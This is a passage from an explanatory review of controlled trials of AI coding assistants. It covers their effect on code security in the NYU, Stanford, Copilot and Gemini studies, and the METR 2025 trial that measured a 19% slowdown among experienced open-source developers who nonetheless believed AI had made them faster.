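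Whether the assistant passes therefore depends largely on the choice of margin. Sandoval and colleagues say that software security has no accepted margin, that they took 10% from medical research, and that any choice is subjective. They published their data so that others can test different margins. In medicine, a margin reflects a judgment about how much harm a treatment's benefits can justify. Similarly, a company might accept 10% more severe bugs in return for faster work if it writes internal scripts, but probably not if it writes software for pacemakers.

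The test also covers only functions that compiled or passed, and the assistant may have affected which ones did. The Stanford comparison of confidence among people with insecure answers has the same problem. If the assistant helps weak programmers finish functions they would otherwise have abandoned, their bugs are counted for the group with the assistant, while the functions that similar students abandon without it are left out. This would make the assistant look worse than it is. The opposite bias could occur if the assistant mainly helps people complete simple functions, which offer fewer opportunities for mistakes.

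The result makes a large increase in severe bugs per line unlikely for students doing this task with this tool. It doesn't support the stronger statement in the paper's abstract that using language models "does not introduce new security risks". An average can stay the same while one kind of flaw becomes more common and another less so, and the data show signs of this.

### Where the bugs came from

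The researchers recorded each suggestion a student accepted so they could compare it with the finished code. Of 564 flaws in the submissions written with the assistant, 63% were in code the students had typed themselves, 16% came directly from a suggestion, and 20% came from a suggestion the student had edited.

These shares need to be compared with the corresponding shares of the code. The students had typed 60% of the lines, taken 16% unchanged from the assistant and edited another 18%. A line from the assistant was therefore about as likely to contain a flaw as a line from a student. Sandoval and colleagues think this makes sense, since a model given careless code tends to produce more of it.

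One severe flaw, called use after free, was more common with the assistant than without. When a program adds an item to the list, it should copy the item's name, but many students stored only the name's address. If another part of the program later frees that memory, the list still refers to it, and an attacker may be able to put something else there.

The logs show that in 17 of the 24 files with this flaw, the assistant suggested it before it appeared in the student's code. In the other seven, the student's code had it first, and in most of those the assistant then suggested it too. One student saw 20 suggestions with the flaw, accepted ten and had five instances in the final file. Another saw 69 but accepted only five. Some students also wrote the flaw without any help, so it is impossible to tell from the logs how many of these files would have been free of it without the assistant.

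The researchers also had the model write the program on its own, repeating each request up to ten times until the code compiled. They checked five of these programs by hand and found that writing past the end of reserved memory was far less common than in the programs from either group of students. Students who used the same model's suggestions had not made that error less often than those who worked without it, which is a reason not to predict the security of people's code from the model's code alone.

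Looking back at the study in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) calls the assistant "basically security-neutral" in this task. He adds that people write so many bugs in C, with or without AI, that the bugs may hide a difference between the groups. The participants were students, and mistakes in a shopping-list program have no consequences. He also warns that both groups wrote plenty of bugs, so doing no worse than the comparison group doesn't make the code safe. He thinks the result could be the opposite in a web application, where stolen logins and injected commands are the main dangers.

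The trial can't confirm or contradict the Stanford finding about confidence. The researchers say their final questionnaire collected only background information, and they report no ratings of how secure the students thought their code was.

### Later experiments with Copilot and Gemini

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, used a commercial product to check the conflicting results. Their 25 participants, 23 of them students, wrote two C programs, one with Copilot and one without, in sessions of up to an hour each. One program signed a user in, and the other carried out a list of transactions. The researchers told participants to write secure code and assigned them to the four combinations of order and tool in rotation rather than at random.

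Two people checked every solution against a list of 11 or 12 possible weaknesses for that program. Among programs that worked, the sign-in solutions averaged 2.5 weaknesses with Copilot and 2.1 without. For the harder transaction program, the averages were 5.2 and 6.0. Neither difference is close to significant (p = 0.44 and p = 0.36). Asare and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Copilot may improve security on difficult problems, based on a difference of less than one weakness per program between a group of ten people and a group of eight.

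Participants also rated the security of their solutions from 1 to 5, and most ratings were 4 or 5. On the transaction program, people with Copilot were more confident than those without it and, unlike at Stanford, also wrote slightly more secure code. The sample is far too small to say whether the ratings were accurate.

The experiment on security libraries that found no fully secure solutions, with or without Copilot, had more experienced participants. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers each wrote two Java programs, one with Copilot and one without, in random order. This version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o and included a chat window. One program had to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other had to count a user's unread emails using OAuth, a system that lets people give a program access to an account without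 revealing their password.

On the email task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot wrote working code, taking 23 minutes on average, compared with only 10 of 22 without it, who took 62 minutes. Copilot hardly changed security, however. On the connection task, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it allowed outdated encryption or failed to rule it out. No one in either group checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach, so an attacker could have impersonated that server.

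The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only seven of the 44 mentioned it in their requests to Copilot, and five of those seven had copied the wording of the task. One of the other two asked Copilot for a security review and received useful advice, but submitted the code without acting on it.

Of the 44 developers, 31 believed they had solved their task securely with Copilot, the same number as without it. On the email task, 17 of 22 believed this with Copilot, compared with 14 without it. On the connection task, 14 did with Copilot, compared with 17 without it.

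*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and used the kind of program that Sandoval had in mind. The researchers paid 159 developers, recruited on a freelance platform, to write part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini and the third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security. In describing their method, they mention assigning participants to groups but not randomizing them, so it is less certain that the groups were comparable. They also excluded 30 people afterwards, mostly for using the wrong tool.

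Each working program could earn up to five points, one for safe password storage and four for avoiding common website weaknesses. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference between the groups isn't significant (p = 0.077), and neither is the difference between paid Gemini and no AI after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065).

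Results on the separate security points vary more than the total score. Without AI, 40% of programs stored passwords unsafely, compared with 17% with free Gemini and 20% with paid Gemini. SQL injection was possible in 21% of programs written without AI, 7% with the free version and 14% with the paid one. But more than nine in ten programs in every group allowed cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended. Some developers mentioned that Gemini had helped them choose a method for scrambling passwords. Hardly anyone mentioned request forgery, so perhaps few thought to ask about it.

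Participants rated the security of their own work at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, apparently on a seven-point scale. The ratings rose in the same order as the scores, but they were high for programs that failed about three of the five checks, with or without AI.

### Experiments with deliberately bad suggestions

Two other groups of researchers manipulated the assistant. Jost and colleagues report that Oh and colleagues had 30 professionals use coding tools in a laboratory, and that those whose tool had been poisoned to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure code. Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as an outdated method for scrambling passwords, and that reminders about security made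 this less common.

Both experiments show that many developers don't filter out bad advice. This suggests that an assistant's effect on security depends mainly on whether its suggestions are better or worse than what the same person would have written alone. Neither experiment measures that effect for an ordinary assistant, because the researchers decided how bad the advice would be.

This would explain much of the pattern in the other trials. In the New York University study, suggested lines were about as buggy as the students' own, and the groups had nearly equal results. The Stanford assistant often suggested trivial ciphers to people who might otherwise have read a library's documentation, and their encryption was worse. Gemini's suggestions for storing passwords were apparently better than what many of the freelancers would have written on their own.

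### Comparing the trials

*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) describes research on this question as fragmented, with results that vary considerably by study design. The table below lists the main differences.

| Trial | Participants | Assistant | Language | Told that security mattered | Security with the assistant | Confidence with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
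| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex in a side window | Python, JavaScript, C | On one task | Worse on four of five tasks (overall p = 0.056) | Higher |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | Codex, completion | C | Yes | Within the 10% margin on one of two tests | No ratings reported |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot, completion | C | Yes | No significant difference | Higher on the harder task |
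| *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* | 44 professionals | Copilot, completion and chat | Java | Yes | No fully secure code in either condition | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly professionals | Gemini, chat | Python | Yes | Slightly better, not significant | Slightly higher |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because imprecise studies can easily reach opposite conclusions. The Stanford estimate is compatible with anything from a large loss of security to no effect, and the New York University estimate with anything from a large gain to a moderate loss.

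The contrast with paid Gemini is harder to attribute to chance. In Jost and colleagues' study, paid Gemini multiplied the odds of passing a security check by 1.54, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 2.25 before correction for multiple comparisons. The Stanford interval for the odds of a secure answer ended at 1.02, so the intervals don't overlap, although the teams defined security differently. The studies also differ in so many other ways that it is impossible to tell which difference matters most.

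Differences in the instructions about security fit the results best. The only trial that found worse security with an assistant was the one whose instructions mostly didn't mention security. People who know that someone will look for vulnerabilities may read suggestions more critically, and reminders did help in Serafini and colleagues' experiment. But this explains the difference between the trials only if the instructions help people with an assistant more than people without one, because making both groups equally careful would leave the gap unchanged. The professionals in the Java experiment also knew about the assessment and still rarely asked Copilot for secure code.

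Perry and colleagues emphasise the programming language. They call the New York University results inconclusive and conclude that such studies should cover several languages. All three trials with C tasks found little or no harm on those tasks. The kinds of flaws common in C may explain this better than the language itself. Most bugs in C programs come from small omissions, such as a missing check, which both people and models often make. In encryption, one wrong choice of method can make the whole answer insecure, and an assistant's first suggestion can make that choice for the programmer. But the type of flaw can't explain everything, because SQL injection seemed to become more common with Codex and less common with Gemini.

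Chat could also be riskier than completion because of how people receive the code. The completion tool in New York offered short pieces of code while students wrote most of the program themselves. At Stanford, participants asked the assistant for whole solutions and copied them, and most of the mistakes in that group came from the assistant. But the professionals who used Gemini also chatted with it and reported adopting more than half of its suggestions, without any loss of security. If chat is riskier, the quality of the answers can outweigh that risk.

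Participants' experience doesn't readily explain the most direct disagreement, which is between the Stanford and New York studies, because both used mostly students. The trials with professionals found no harm, but they also used newer models, so the effect of experience can't be separated from that of the model. Professionals may be better at spotting bad suggestions, but they may also lose more when they accept one, since their own code would have been better. To measure the effect of experience, a trial would have to give students and professionals the same tool and tasks.

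Results also differ because the trials measured security differently. The New York researchers counted bugs, while the Stanford raters judged whether the code was secure. Suppose a programmer with an assistant encrypts messages with a trivial cipher but makes no other mistake, while a programmer without one uses a sound cipher but forgets three minor checks. The programmer with the assistant has fewer bugs but less secure code, because an attacker can read the messages.

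All-or-nothing security ratings can hide harm from an assistant. In the Java experiment, every program had at least one flaw, so the share of secure programs was zero in both groups and no assistant could have lowered it. The developers' individual mistakes are more informative, but most were either nearly universal or very rare, and a difference between two and one out of 22 people is not evidence of an effect.

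The age of the model may matter more than all of these. Asare and colleagues considered the different tools the most important reason for the conflicting results, even though they were all relatives of Codex. The later trials used systems trained years afterwards, which may give better advice about well-known problems such as password storage. No trial has compared an old and a new model on the same tasks with randomly assigned users.

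### Newer models and coding agents

Testing a model without people is much faster than running a trial, which makes it an appealing way to update the older results. After the sessions in the Java experiment, the researchers reopened 38 of the developers' conversations with Copilot and asked it to improve the code according to "security best practices". It fixed outdated encryption settings in 13 of 14 cases and the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. On the email task, it gave no advice about several serious omissions, including the missing protections against forged requests and stolen login codes.

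This test measures what GPT-4o could do when asked the right question, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026. A newer model would probably fix more. But the test would still leave out the step where the developers failed, because almost none of them had asked for a security review. It also doesn't measure whether people would accept the corrections, or check their code less carefully because they expect the model to find the problems. Like the early tests of Copilot, it has no comparison group of people working without an AI assistant.

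There seems to be no controlled trial yet of how the coding agents of 2026 affect code security. In the closest study, which has no comparison group, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them work on security-related tasks with Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal. None included a security requirement in their first request, although some had just explained the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. The researchers conclude that developers now think about security when they review code rather than when they write it, and that they do so less consistently under time pressure. Some participants had developed precautions that worked when they remembered to use them, such as restricting what the agent may do or asking it at the end whether any security concerns remained.

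## The METR trial of 2025: design and measured slowdown

In the security trials, participants wrote small programs researchers had invented for the trials. METR instead paid developers to do real work on software they already maintained, and another maintainer usually reviewed the result before it went into the project. METR told the developers it wanted to know how much AI helped them because, if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that research may produce better AI, which speeds it up further.

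Becker and colleagues collected the data behind their estimate of a 19% slowdown between February and June 2025. METR (2026) gives the estimate a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The data suggest a slowdown but are compatible with one too small to notice.

### Developers, projects and tasks

METR looked for developers through professional contacts, online forums and emails to regular contributors to popular GitHub projects. Of the 51 people who filled in a survey, it chose about 20 who had time and knew their project well. It later dropped three developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating, and excluded their tasks. The results cover 16 developers and 14 projects, including scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years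 and made 1,500 changes to it.

The 14 projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One project with 8 million lines raises that average considerably, and half of the projects had around 300,000 lines or fewer.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway. METR asked them to split any task that would take more than about two hours. One task was to repair a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer predicted that the repair would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to the condition without AI, and the developer finished the repair in 24 minutes.

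Developers logged only active work, which included changes they made after a reviewer's comments but not the days they spent waiting for the reviewer. If a developer used AI to submit a rough version quickly and then spent an hour repairing it, that hour counted. The projects also had strict standards, so developers could not easily save time by submitting worse code.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues considered a bonus for each completed task but thought it might lead them to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Hourly pay gives developers no reason to hurry, but this applies equally to tasks with and without AI.

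When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. METR provided subscriptions to Cursor Pro, trained each developer in a half-hour call and occasionally emailed tips after watching recordings of their work. On the other tasks, developers could not use generative AI, although they could use search engines, some of which rely on it. In 44 recordings of work with AI allowed, developers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34% of tasks, its extended-reasoning version on 25%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of all tasks with AI allowed and its chat on 48%.

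### From logged times to the 19% estimate

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but they were also somewhat harder. Before the tasks were randomly assigned, developers had predicted how long each would take without AI, and these predictions averaged 116 minutes for the AI-allowed tasks and 106 minutes for the others. This difference in predicted time could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), so it doesn't suggest that the randomization failed, but it means the 34% figure overstates the slowdown.

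Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty with a regression:

log(T) = α + β × AI + δ × log(F) + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. ε is the difference left over, due to everything else that made the task quicker or slower. The regression finds the values of α, β and δ that minimize the sum of the squares of these differences. β then measures how the time taken differed, for tasks with the same forecast, between those where AI was allowed and those where it was not.

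The logarithms are there because a tool probably changes times by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of minutes. An extra 20 minutes doubles a 20-minute task but hardly matters in a task that takes a day. A difference between two logarithms corresponds to a ratio between two times, so the change in completion time is:

S = e^β − 1

A 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The researchers calculated the confidence interval for β and converted its endpoints to S with the same formula, so the interval for S extends further above 19% than below it. The published interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but well above the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new claims about AI.

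The forecast is a good control for difficulty because developers made it before random assignment and it predicted the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 in both conditions. Adjusting for it removes predictable variation in the times, which makes the comparison less noisy.

Forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI were about 9% higher for the tasks where AI was allowed. Adjusting proportionally for this would reduce the 34% to about 22%. The remaining difference probably comes from the use of logarithms, because a few very long tasks affect an ordinary average more than an average of logarithms.

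β can be converted into a ratio of average times only if the times are spread about equally around their forecasts in both conditions. If tasks done with AI sometimes took minutes and sometimes a whole afternoon, their average time would be higher than the formula gives. In the first version of their paper, Becker and colleagues reported no sign of unequal spread. They also tried four other calculations, including the simple ratio and a regression that adjusts for differences between developers, and all showed a slowdown.

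The logged times closely match the recordings. On tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% according to the developers' logs and 25% according to video length. The time spent after review is less certain, because 27 tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study. For these, the researchers filled in the average for each condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They also tested two extreme assumptions: adding an hour to only the unreviewed tasks with AI gave a slowdown of 23%, and adding it to only those without AI gave 14%.

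### What 246 tasks by 16 people can show

Six developers completed more than half of the tasks, and one completed only two. If AI slows some people down and speeds others up, the result depends partly on who those six were.

The published interval treats the tasks as independent apart from their forecasts. Becker and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because they did not draw the developers at random from a larger population and because they randomized tasks, not developers. On this reading, the interval measures only how much the estimate for these 16 developers could have changed under a different random assignment. Applying the result to experienced open-source developers in general also requires allowing for differences between developers.

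The researchers used two methods to account for possible similarities among tasks done by the same developer. Clustered standard errors gave intervals similar to the main one. A two-stage bootstrap gave a somewhat wider interval. It repeatedly draws 16 developers at random from the 16 in the trial, allowing repeats, and then draws tasks from each, which shows how much the estimate depends on who took part. Because the main interval starts at +2%, even a slightly wider one could include zero.

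When estimated separately, 12 of the 16 developers (75%) were slower with AI. If AI had no effect and each developer were equally likely to come out faster or slower, at least 12 would come out slower about 4% of the time. The slowdown therefore doesn't come from one or two unlucky people. But most of these estimates rest on fewer than 20 tasks, which is too few to tell which developers really benefited.

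### Where the time went

METR had people with programming experience label 128 screen recordings, totaling 143 hours, in steps of about ten seconds. The labels covered 27 activities, such as reading code, writing a prompt and running tests. METR excluded recordings with cheating, technical problems or a length that differed by more than 20% from the logged time, which left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours.

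With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They also spent somewhat more of their time idle, with nothing happening on the screen. Some of this may have been waiting, since one developer said he went on Twitter while the AI worked, though another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

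When AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting. In a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, this would be about 11 minutes and 5 minutes, or most of the 19 extra minutes. If the recorded tasks were typical, the time developers saved on coding and searching was slightly less than the time they spent on prompts and the extra idle time.

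The recorded tasks may not have been typical, however. Becker and colleagues labelled shorter recordings first to get through more of them, so long tasks, in which an agent has more opportunities to go wrong, are probably underrepresented. Many developers also did not record small changes after a review.

### Possible explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible contributors to the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They originally listed 20 and later added a possible bias in recruitment. The table groups the contributors by what the researchers concluded about each.

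| Verdict | Possible contributors |
|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Too much optimism about AI; familiarity with the project; size and complexity of the project; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacks |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse because of the study; unusual tasks; wider task scope; task order; recruitment bias; preference for easier work over faster work; poor first versions; poor use of AI tools; waiting for the AI; settings and prompts that get too little out of the models |
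| Unlikely (6) | Unfamiliar code editor; cheating or too little use of AI; dropped tasks; choice of time measure; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

METR describes its analysis of what contributed to the slowdown as speculative and warns against relying on any single piece of evidence, because the trial was too small to compare many subgroups. Unlike the other likely contributors, developers' excessive optimism can't explain why the tool slowed them down, though it can explain why they kept using it.

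Familiarity with the task is the explanation for the slowdown that has the most direct support. For the second half of the tasks, developers rated in advance how much experience they had with that type of task and how much documentation they would need. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well and on those they could do mostly from memory. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of his project, thought an agent had no chance of outperforming him. Experts already know where a change belongs and what it should look like, so the assistant can only save them typing.

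The evidence about project size comes mainly from developers' comments. One said the AI made strange changes in other parts of the code, which he had to find and remove. Another noticed that edits tended to fail in very large files. Becker and colleagues also point out that earlier trials, which found that AI saved time, mostly used small new programs. Those trials differed from this one in several other ways, so the comparison can't show how much size matters.

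Unreliable output took up developers' time because they had to read suggestions before they could reject them. They accepted fewer than 44% of what Cursor generated. Suppose a suggestion takes five minutes to request, wait for and read. If developers accept 44% of suggestions, an accepted one has to save them more than 11 minutes of work to make up for the time spent on all the suggestions. An accepted suggestion saves less time if the code needs repairs. All the developers said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he deleted everything and wrote the solution himself.

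Many of the repairs concerned things that no one had written down. One developer said he knew a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software, but the model lacked information about the data the code would have to handle. He found such knowledge very hard to put into a prompt. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor and said it didn't make its changes in the right place.

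These explanations overlap. Old, large projects have more unwritten rules, which the most experienced developers know best, and a model without that information produces more code that developers reject. The trial provides reasonable evidence that this combination makes AI less useful, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown each cause accounts for.

### Objections to the design

Inexperience with Cursor may not explain the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before the study. Those with and without Cursor experience had similar slowdowns, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had already spent with Cursor, before and during the study, and saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

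Only one developer in the original analysis had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. This could have meant that Cursor speeds developers up after enough practice. After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. With both developers in the group, the estimated effect is about zero. The researchers reported this in a footnote but left the original chart unchanged to keep their method consistent.

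Two people are too few to show whether practice helps. Someone may spend hundreds of hours with a tool because it suits the way they work. If so, other people would not get the same benefit from the same practice. Becker and colleagues also suggest that heavy users may become slower without AI because they lose practice in writing code themselves. AI would then appear to help them more even if their speed with it had not changed.

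The study may also have encouraged developers to use AI more than they normally would. Several said that taking part sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. The researchers later asked developers whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. In their summary, they call the slowdowns similar across the three groups, but in the chart caption they report a greater slowdown among developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible. With 16 people in three groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, but overuse may still explain part of the 19% slowdown.

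It is harder to rule out that developers took longer because they did more on each task when AI was allowed. They fixed each task's description before the task was randomly assigned, but many descriptions left room for extra tests, documentation or features. With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, although this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, they took longer partly because they achieved more, but it may also have been padding. The trial did not measure the value of the finished work. Developers who thought AI had widened their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts, but that comparison relies on their own impressions.

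No developer reported saving the no-AI tasks for their most productive hours, though the researchers could not fully check this. Developers who rely heavily on AI may also have chosen not to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. No one raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would probably not join another such study for that reason.

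Dropped tasks could bias the result if developers gave up on hard tasks more often when they could not use AI. The remaining tasks without AI would then be easier, which would make AI seem to slow people down. Developers ran out of time for seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among developers with no such unfinished tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

The developers also deliberately dropped 24 other tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. The researchers reviewed these tasks, asked the developers about them, and concluded that the ban on AI was not the reason, but they don't report how many of the 24 were in each condition. This matters because the completed tasks were split somewhat unevenly for fair coin flips, with 136 using AI and 110 without it (p = 0.10), and the original split would have been almost even if nearly all the dropped tasks had been ones without AI.

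If all 11 tasks dropped as too hard had belonged to the condition without AI, and each would have taken three times as long as other tasks with the same forecast, including them would reduce the slowdown from 19% to about 8%. This is an extreme case, and there is no evidence that it happened. A count of the dropped tasks in each condition would largely settle the question.

An unfamiliar code editor probably didn't cause the slowdown, since developers who used similar editors in both conditions were slowed by 24%. The recordings show three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 tasks. On about 16% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, the developers did not prompt a model. Both behaviours would normally make the measured effect smaller than the effect of actual use.

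### What the result does not show

METR expected people to overgeneralize the result. In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) said many readers had applied the findings of an earlier paper, on the length of tasks AI can complete, to all tasks rather than only to software tasks that a program can score automatically. This was one reason METR included the developers' experience, project size, and the number of developers and tasks in the new study's main chart.

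Becker and colleagues say their evidence does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, because their participants were unusually familiar with unusually large projects. The result is consistent with large gains for people who start a new project or work on code they don't know, and it is not evidence about other occupations. Even these developers may have been faster on some tasks, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest time savings.

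The METR researchers also leave open the possibility that the models of the time could have helped these developers in some other way. In ordinary use, Cursor requested at most a few thousand tokens, or pieces of words, from a model at a time. A system could instead have several agents attempt the same task and use another model to pick the best result. Training a model on the project might also have helped. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right on their own, but usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

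The developers finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code very well. METR's later study of late-2025 tools found signs of a speedup, but it had serious selection effects.

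## Why the METR developers believed they had been faster

Across the 246 tasks in the METR trial, the developers forecast an average of about 112 minutes per task without AI and 85 with it, a reduction of 24%. Afterwards they still estimated that AI had reduced their completion time by 20%, although the trial measured a 19% increase.

METR considered presenting the trial mainly as a gap between developers' expectations and AI's actual effect, without emphasising whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. Based on the published confidence interval, the measured effect is about 2.2 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate). It is about five standard errors from the 20% saving that developers reported on average, ignoring the uncertainty in that average.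 Even in the extreme case where correcting for bias from dropped tasks reduces the slowdown to 8%, a gap of 28 percentage points would remain.

### What developers and experts believed

The 20% figure comes from a single exit-survey question about how much AI had decreased or increased "the time it took you to complete the issues as part of this experiment" (this report calls issues tasks). Developers answered with a multiple of their speed, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast, 1 meant it had made no difference, and 0.5 meant it had made them half as fast. A 20% reduction in time corresponds to an answer of 1.25, and the measured slowdown corresponds to 0.84.

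Becker and colleagues weighted each answer by the number of tasks the developer had completed, so the six most active developers account for more than half of the average. They do not list the 16 individual answers, so it is unclear whether nearly everyone believed they had saved a modest amount of time or a few people believed they had saved a very large amount.

The spread of the answers also affects the average. Suppose two developers with equally many tasks answer that they worked 1 and 1.5 times as fast with AI. Their average speed is 1.25 times normal, which means 20% less time. But if the researchers first convert the answers into times, the developers took 100% and 67% as long as they would have without AI, and the average saving is 17%. Becker and colleagues describe averaging "ratios of times" without making clear which calculation they used. The choice matters little unless the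 answers varied widely.

People outside the trial were even more optimistic. While it was still running, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. On average, the economists expected tasks to take 39% less time with AI and the machine-learning experts 38% less. Both groups had read a description of the design, including the size and age of each project and the fact that the developers were experienced contributors.

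The experts also had a financial reason to be accurate. Most could earn up to $50, and about a third could earn up to $100. The payment fell with the square of the error in the predicted speed multiple. Someone who predicted 39% less time, or 1.64 times the speed, would have earned about $18 of the possible $50, and any prediction above 1.84 times the speed would have earned nothing. The experts' predictions show that people could overestimate the effect without having used AI in the trial, so how the developers felt while working can't be the only reason for such estimates.

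### Accurate times and a wrong effect

The developers logged their times accurately and could tell in advance which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not.

A correlation measures whether the tasks with longer forecasts also took longer, not whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. If every forecast is exactly half the true time, the correlation is still 1.

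The developers evidently knew how long their work took without AI but misjudged how long it would take with it. Tasks took two hours on average, a figure raised by a few very long ones, and those with AI allowed took 34% longer than the rest. This implies averages of roughly 101 minutes without AI and 135 with it. For the tasks they did without AI, the developers had forecast an average of 106 minutes, close to the actual figure. For the tasks with AI allowed, they had forecast 87 minutes with AI and 116 without, so these tasks took longer with AI than the developers had expected them to take without it.

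The developers could also partly rank tasks by how well they suited AI. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers had forecast AI would save. The slowdown was smaller in groups with larger forecast savings, and there was none in the group with forecasts of at least 33%. However, the developers were too optimistic about all three groups.

A developer can keep accurate records and still misjudge how AI affects their speed, as this invented example shows. Maya does three tasks with AI. The table gives her forecasts and logged times in minutes. The last column shows how long each task would have taken her without AI, which she never finds out.

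| Task | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Logged time with AI | True time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 40 | 30 | 48 | 40 |
| Add an option | 80 | 60 | 96 | 80 |
| Reorganise a file | 120 | 90 | 144 | 120 |
| Total | 240 | 180 | 288 | 240 |

Maya's log is correct to the minute, and her forecasts with AI correlate perfectly with the logged times. AI made her work take 20% longer. She can see that she needed 288 minutes instead of the 180 she had expected, but she does not have to blame AI, because software tasks often turn out harder than they look. If these were 60% harder than she had thought, they would have taken 384 minutes without AI instead of the 240 she had forecast. By that reasoning, AI saved her 25% of the time, as she had expected.

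She could discover the mistake by checking whether her tasks without AI also overran. The METR developers had done both kinds of task, and the outline for their exit interviews included going through their logged data. But one developer's data are very noisy. Developers in the trial completed about 15 tasks each on average. Consider a developer who did eight tasks with AI and eight without, and whom AI slowed by 19%. If her times varied around her forecasts as much as times did across the whole trial, she could expect a 95% confidence interval from about 35% less time to 118% more. She would need nearly 40 tasks in total for the interval to exclude a 20% saving.

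One developer in the trial spent 4 hours and 20 minutes with AI on writing tests that he had expected to take an hour, but he also finished a bug fix without AI in 6 minutes instead of the 20 he had expected. Another participant, Ruben Bloom, writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that his individual interval ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. Most of that range is slowdown, but he doubts that it proves his memory of the work "unambiguously wrong". He is right about his own case, because the trial shows that the developers were too optimistic as a group, but not which individuals were.

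### Possible explanations

The trial measured the gap but did not test what caused it. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the cause was a question "our work does not fully speak to". The explanations below are therefore conjectures, although the trial's data make some more plausible than others.

The simplest explanation is that the developers already believed AI made them faster, and nothing in their work showed them otherwise. They forecast a 24% time saving before the study and estimated 20% afterwards, but this small decrease may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because a forecast and a later estimate answer different questions. The experts' forecasts suggest that the belief was common in 2025. As Maya's example shows, ordinary work gives developers little evidence against it, because nobody does the same task both with and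 without AI. This explains why a wrong belief would persist, but not where it came from.

Several people think that AI made the work feel easier and that developers mistook ease for speed. Quentin Anthony, who took part in the trial, told the newsletter Engineering Enablement that people overestimate the speedup because AI is so much fun to use. When they finally solve a long bug, he said, they think about how much more they enjoyed talking to an AI than struggling alone, not about the hours they spent. Another participant said repetitive work became a kind of game of trying to get the agent to do everything, though he did not think this was faster. Sean Goedecke, who wrote about the trial on his blog, thinks lower mental effort is the most likely explanation.

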